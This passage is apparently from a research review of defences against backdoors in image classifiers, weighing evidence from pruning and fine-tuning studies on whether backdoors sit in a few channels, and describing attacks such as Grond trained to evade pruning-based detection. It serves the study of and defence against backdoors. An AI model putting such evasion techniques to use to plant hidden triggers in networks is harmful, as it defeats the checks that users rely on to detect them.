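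The amount of clean data used for plain fine-tuning is also unclear. Xu, Liu and colleagues state that they used 1%, but the supplement's default is 5%, the same as for fine-pruning. If both defences used 5%, the comparison would be fairer than it looks, but the DFST result would be even harder to explain.

### What a benchmark would have to report

At a minimum, a benchmark should test each network four times: as supplied, after pruning alone, after fine-tuning alone and after both. The two fine-tuning runs should use the same images, learning rate and number of steps. The 2018 tests on ordinary attacks come close to this design, with the pruning results reported separately. For speech, those results show that pruning caused most of the drop in attack success. For faces, either step alone was enough to disable the backdoor, so the result after both gives no further evidence about where the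 backdoor sits.

Results at several pruning ratios are also useful. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports them for a fine-pruned network that generates molecules, and measures clean performance as the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid.

| Share pruned | Attack success rate | Valid molecules without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | not stated |
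| 20% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 54% | 86% |
| 40% | 47% | 55% |

A paper that gave only one row could make the same defence look useless or moderately effective, depending on the row. Every row includes fine-tuning, and none shows fine-tuning without pruning, so we can't be confident that pruning the neurons caused the fall to 67% at a ratio of 20%.

The benchmark should also state whether "fine-pruning" included any fine-tuning. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) uses the name for an experiment in which clean accuracy and attack success both stay high over a wide range of pruning and then fall sharply together. The paper describes removing neurons that are inactive on clean images but doesn't mention fine-tuning. If the network was only pruned, the curve suggests that the backdoor depended on neurons the network also needed. If the researchers also fine-tuned it at each pruning level, the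 curve is much weaker evidence of this, because fine-tuning could have changed both rates.

For each pruned network, readers also need to know the layer, the number of channels removed, the mean activation of those channels on clean images, and the network's accuracy on clean images before fine-tuning. Papers should also state the stopping rule and whether it used triggered images.

Another control would test whether the ranking of channels matters. A researcher could remove randomly chosen active channels until clean accuracy fell as much as in ordinary pruning, then fine-tune both networks in the same way. If the backdoor disappeared equally often in both, pruning would be helping by giving fine-tuning more mistakes to correct, not by finding dormant channels that carry the backdoor. The pruning-aware speech network would be a good one to test first, because fine-tuning worked far better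 on it after pruning.

All of these results need to be reported with clean accuracy, because fine-tuning can badly damage a network. When Wu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image classifier without the usual convolutional layers, the success rate of a patch attack fell from 94% to 9%, but clean accuracy also fell from 95% to 42%. Much of the apparent repair could therefore have been general damage to the network.

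Most of these measurements would take little extra work, since the code already ranks the channels and tests the network as it prunes. Wu, Chen and colleagues do report how many neurons Wu and Wang's method removed against SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to images. It removed 328 with 5% of the training data poisoned and 466 with 10%.

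## Can a backdoor be spread over many channels?

When pruning dormant channels fails, the backdoor may depend on channels that clean inputs also use, which is how *Temporal Poisoning* explains its own results. There could still be only a few such channels. But the backdoor may also be spread over so many channels that removing a few doesn't stop it. Ranking channels by their activity on clean inputs can't distinguish these cases. Two studies ranked channels by their response to the real trigger, and both also trained backdoors to leave less trace inside the network.

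### Pruning the channels that respond most

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri trained two architectures, DenseNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The trigger was a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner, and 5% of the training images contained it. They ranked the channels of one hidden layer by

|mean activation on clean images − mean activation on triggered images|

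and pruned from the largest difference down until the backdoor was gone. This ranking comes from an earlier defence, in which the user has to reconstruct the trigger. Tan and Shokri used the real trigger, which gives pruning a better chance than any user would have.

A channel that carries the backdoor doesn't have to be dormant to rank high on this list. A channel whose activation averages 1.6 on clean images and 7.2 on triggered ones has a difference of 5.6, so pruning by difference removes it early. Liu and colleagues ranked channels by clean activation alone, so they would have removed it late or not at all.

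| Architecture | Images | Aim of training | Cost of removing the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Traffic signs | Ordinary backdoor | About 8% of accuracy |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary backdoor | Accuracy fell below 40% first |
| VGG | Traffic signs | Ordinary backdoor | Accuracy fell below 40% first |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | Make clean and triggered activations alike | Accuracy fell to 20% |

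The two failures on ordinary backdoors are a problem for the concentration claim. In both networks, early pruning lowered clean accuracy without lowering the attack success rate as much, so the channels that responded most to the trigger mattered more for classifying clean images than for the backdoor. These backdoors may have had many carriers, more than they needed, or a few carriers that the ranking placed too low. Tan and Shokri left both networks out of the rest of their pruning comparison, so we can't tell which.

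Tan and Shokri trained the VGG network in the last row with a different aim, to make it hard for a second network to distinguish triggered images from clean ones using only the activations in that layer. Pruning did not completely remove the backdoor until accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

That result doesn't show that the backdoor was spread over many channels, because the training also undermined the ranking. If a channel that carries the backdoor has nearly the same mean activation with and without the trigger, it ranks low on the difference between them and is pruned late. A backdoor carried by five such channels could survive as much pruning as one carried by 50.

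The match between clean and triggered activations can't have been perfect, because the later layers receive only these activations. If triggered images had produced the same activations as clean images in the same proportions, the network would have put only about one in ten of them in the attacker's target class. For the backdoor to work, triggered images have to produce activations that resemble those of clean images from that class. At this layer, the backdoor could therefore rely on however many channels normally identify the target class.

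Losing the ability to recognise one class out of ten should lower accuracy by only about ten points, though, and this network's accuracy fell far more. Either the backdoor also used other channels, or pruning removed many unrelated channels before reaching the ones that carried the backdoor.

### A quiet channel can be a carrier

Tan and Shokri also retrained the DenseNet traffic-sign network that pruning had repaired, this time aiming to keep the backdoor in the same channels but make their activations much smaller. Pruning could no longer remove the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell sharply, and the attack success rate rose because removing clean channels made the backdoor's signal stronger relative to what was left.

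Later layers can make up for a small activation with a large weight. The training was meant to preserve the backdoor's path through the network, not to spread it over more channels, but the channels carrying the backdoor would still have looked unremarkable in a plot of each channel's response.

So a small response is poor evidence that a backdoor has spread, and the other study's evidence for spreading comes mainly from such plots.

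### Prominent channels after ordinary training

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the response of each of the 512 channels in the last stage of a ResNet-18, using the trigger-activated change that Zheng and colleagues introduced:

response = average over images of √(sum over positions of (activation with trigger − activation without trigger)²)

They studied 12 earlier attacks and found prominent channels, whose responses stood well above the rest of the layer.

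They then tested whether these channels mattered by zeroing every channel whose response exceeded a chosen cut-off. For each of ten of the attacks, they found a cut-off that left clean accuracy high and the attack success rate low. The paper doesn't say how many channels were removed, and finding the right cut-off required triggered images. But the test shows that in each of the ten networks, the channels with the strongest responses included some that the backdoor needed and that clean accuracy largely didn't depend on.

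Zheng and colleagues provide a limit on how many channels must be pruned. They use only the network's weights to calculate an upper bound on how much each channel's output can change for a given change in the image. In every layer, they prune the channels whose bound is unusually high, which on CIFAR-10 means more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

However the bounds are distributed, at most 1/(1 + 3²), or a tenth, of a layer's channels can have bounds three or more standard deviations above average. In a layer of 512 channels, that is 51 at most. Pruning the channels above this cut-off reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues used a cut-off of five standard deviations, which at most 1/26 of the channels, or 19 out of 512, can exceed. The average success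 rate of seven attacks fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell by about one point.

This is good evidence that backdoors are concentrated after ordinary training. Most of these attacks only poisoned the training data, and none was designed to avoid this kind of pruning. A backdoor spread over most of the network, with more carriers than it needed, should have survived the loss of a tenth of each layer. But a backdoor that needed nearly all of its many carriers could still have failed. A sharp fall in a pruning curve likewise doesn't show how many carriers there were.

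The method doesn't work equally well on every network. Zheng and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of a 3 × 3 patch to 1.4%. Xu, Liu and colleagues applied it to a patch of the same size, also in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the success rate was still 49%. Wu and Wang's pruning reduced the rate to 1.1% in the same network, so the network did contain a small enough set of channels to prune.

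### Grond, a backdoor trained to avoid prominent channels

Xu, Liu and colleagues then built their own attack, Grond. They train the network in a way meant to stop any channel from becoming unusually sensitive to changes in the image. The trigger is faint noise over the whole image, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

Grond's response plot shows few prominent channels. When Xu, Liu and colleagues pruned the most responsive channels, clean accuracy fell, and they concluded that Grond spreads the backdoor over more channels.

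The table compares Grond with three of the earlier attacks after three kinds of pruning that do not use the trigger. AdvDoor is the most useful comparison because it has the same trigger and target class as Grond.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Wu and Wang's pruning | Zheng and colleagues' pruning | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
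| AdvDoor | 100% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 44.6% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% |

All three methods were far less effective against Grond than against AdvDoor, and the trigger alone can't explain the difference. AdvDoor uses wrong labels and Grond uses correct ones, but the labels don't fully explain it either, because the pruning method of Zheng and colleagues worked on the ResNet-18 when Xu, Liu and colleagues removed Grond's special training and kept the correct labels. The method didn't work on InceptionNeXt, another architecture, where the attack success rate was still 96.6% without the special training.

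The special training also helped ordinary attacks survive Wu and Wang's pruning. The improvement was largest for attacks such as BadNets and Blend, and small for WaNet and two others that change the image only slightly. Xu, Liu and colleagues suspect that such small changes work only if they produce prominent features inside the network.

These comparisons are evidence against a general rule that backdoors are concentrated in a few channels. A network can learn a working backdoor without the few outlying channels that these methods look for, so most other networks have them because of how they were trained. Ordinary training does seem to produce them often, and an ordinary attacker has no reason to avoid them. Exceptions include the two networks that Tan and Shokri couldn't repair. Language models seem to vary too, since *ToxScreen* (2026) found one kind of backdoor at least as distributed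 as general capability.

It is less clear that Grond has many carriers. Pruning by response gives evidence about whether the carriers are distinct from the channels that clean images need, not about how many carriers there are. If Grond had only five carriers and clean images needed all five, removing them would also lower clean accuracy. Such overlap is likely because the attacker designs the trigger's noise to make a separate clean network output the target class, so channels that detect that class's normal features may also respond to the trigger.

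Surviving the three methods isn't enough to show that a backdoor is spread over many channels either. Narcissus, another attack with correct labels, survived two of them at least as well as Grond did. Yet it was presumably among the ten attacks that pruning by response could remove, so those two methods missed a set of channels that could have been pruned to remove the backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues' method failed on Grond, but this is especially weak evidence because Grond's training suppresses the quantity the method measures. Wu and Wang's method, a more independent test, lowered clean accuracy by two points and left the backdoor almost intact.

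### Does a flat profile mean that many channels carry the backdoor?

In a ResNet-18, there is a simple way to get from a channel's response to its effect. The network averages each of the last 512 channels over all positions and calculates the class scores directly from those averages. So the amount that a channel adds to the lead of the attacker's class over the true class is

contribution = (weight towards attacker's class − weight towards true class) × change in the channel's average

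Suppose the trigger raises all 512 averages by 1, which gives a flat profile. For 500 of the channels, the difference between the two weights is 0.01, so together they contribute 5. For the other 12 it is 2, so they contribute 24. If the true class led by 10 before the trigger appeared, those 12 channels are enough to change the answer and the other 500 are not, but all 512 look the same in the profile.

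A large response can be equally misleading. If the trigger moves an activation of 5 from one position to another, the channel's response is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The channel's average stays the same, so this response has no effect on the scores.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) remeasured ten attacks, including Grond. Two of the four had also worked on the Grond paper. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a channel can respond to the trigger without influencing the output, and propose a measure that combines response and influence. They divide each channel's response by that of the same channel in a clean network, then multiply the result by Zheng and colleagues' upper bound, which they describe as an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers.

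Dividing by the clean network's response is a useful correction, because strong noise changes activations in any network. But the combined measure still doesn't show how much a channel contributes to the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues calculate the bound used in the multiplication from the weights between the image and the channel, so it limits how strongly the channel can react but doesn't include the weights that later layers apply to the channel's output.

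Tajalli and colleagues trained Grond 15 times on CIFAR-10, with three different target classes, and compared it with 28 networks containing four other backdoors.

| Measure | Grond, range over 15 runs | Lowest value in the other 28 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 3.44–4.60 | 6.04 |
| Combined measure | 1.68–1.87 | 3.61 |

The attack success rate was at least 80% in all 15 runs, so these low values don't come from backdoors that failed to form. But Grond's training directly limits the upper bound, which is also part of the combined measure. On the plain response to the trigger, Grond's values overlapped with those of the other networks. Tajalli and colleagues appear to report this measure only for the most responsive channel in the last convolutional layer. The overlap therefore shows that Grond's most responsive channel doesn't always respond less than an ordinary backdoor's, but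 the whole profiles may still differ.

### What one layer can miss

The response plots for Grond cover only the last stage of the network. Zheng and colleagues plotted every layer of a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor and found channels with extremely high responses in some layers but not others. A flat profile in the last stage therefore doesn't rule out prominent channels in an earlier layer.

A backdoor can look far more concentrated in one layer than in another, as it did in Wu and Wang's small digit network. Grond's backdoor could depend on a few channels in an early layer and still look widely spread in the last one, so researchers have to specify the layer when they claim that a certain number of channels carry a backdoor.

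Averaging over channels can hide even an extremely concentrated backdoor, such as DFBA, the attack that uses one neuron per layer. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a response of 413 for DFBA and 3.9 for an ordinary patch. But they average their combined measure over all the channels in the last convolutional layer, so the one channel that carries the backdoor almost disappears. On that measure, DFBA scored 10.2, below the patch's 16.2.

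Wu and Wang's pruning, which can remove channels from any layer, is some evidence that Grond has no easily found bottleneck earlier in the network. A direct test would be to take a triggered image, reset a few channels in one layer to their values on the clean version of that image, and check whether the network then classifies it correctly. Researchers could repeat this in every layer, starting with the channels that have the largest effect on the attacker's class. If resetting a few channels in any one layer stopped the attack, Grond would have a bottleneck there, even if its profile in the last stage is flat.
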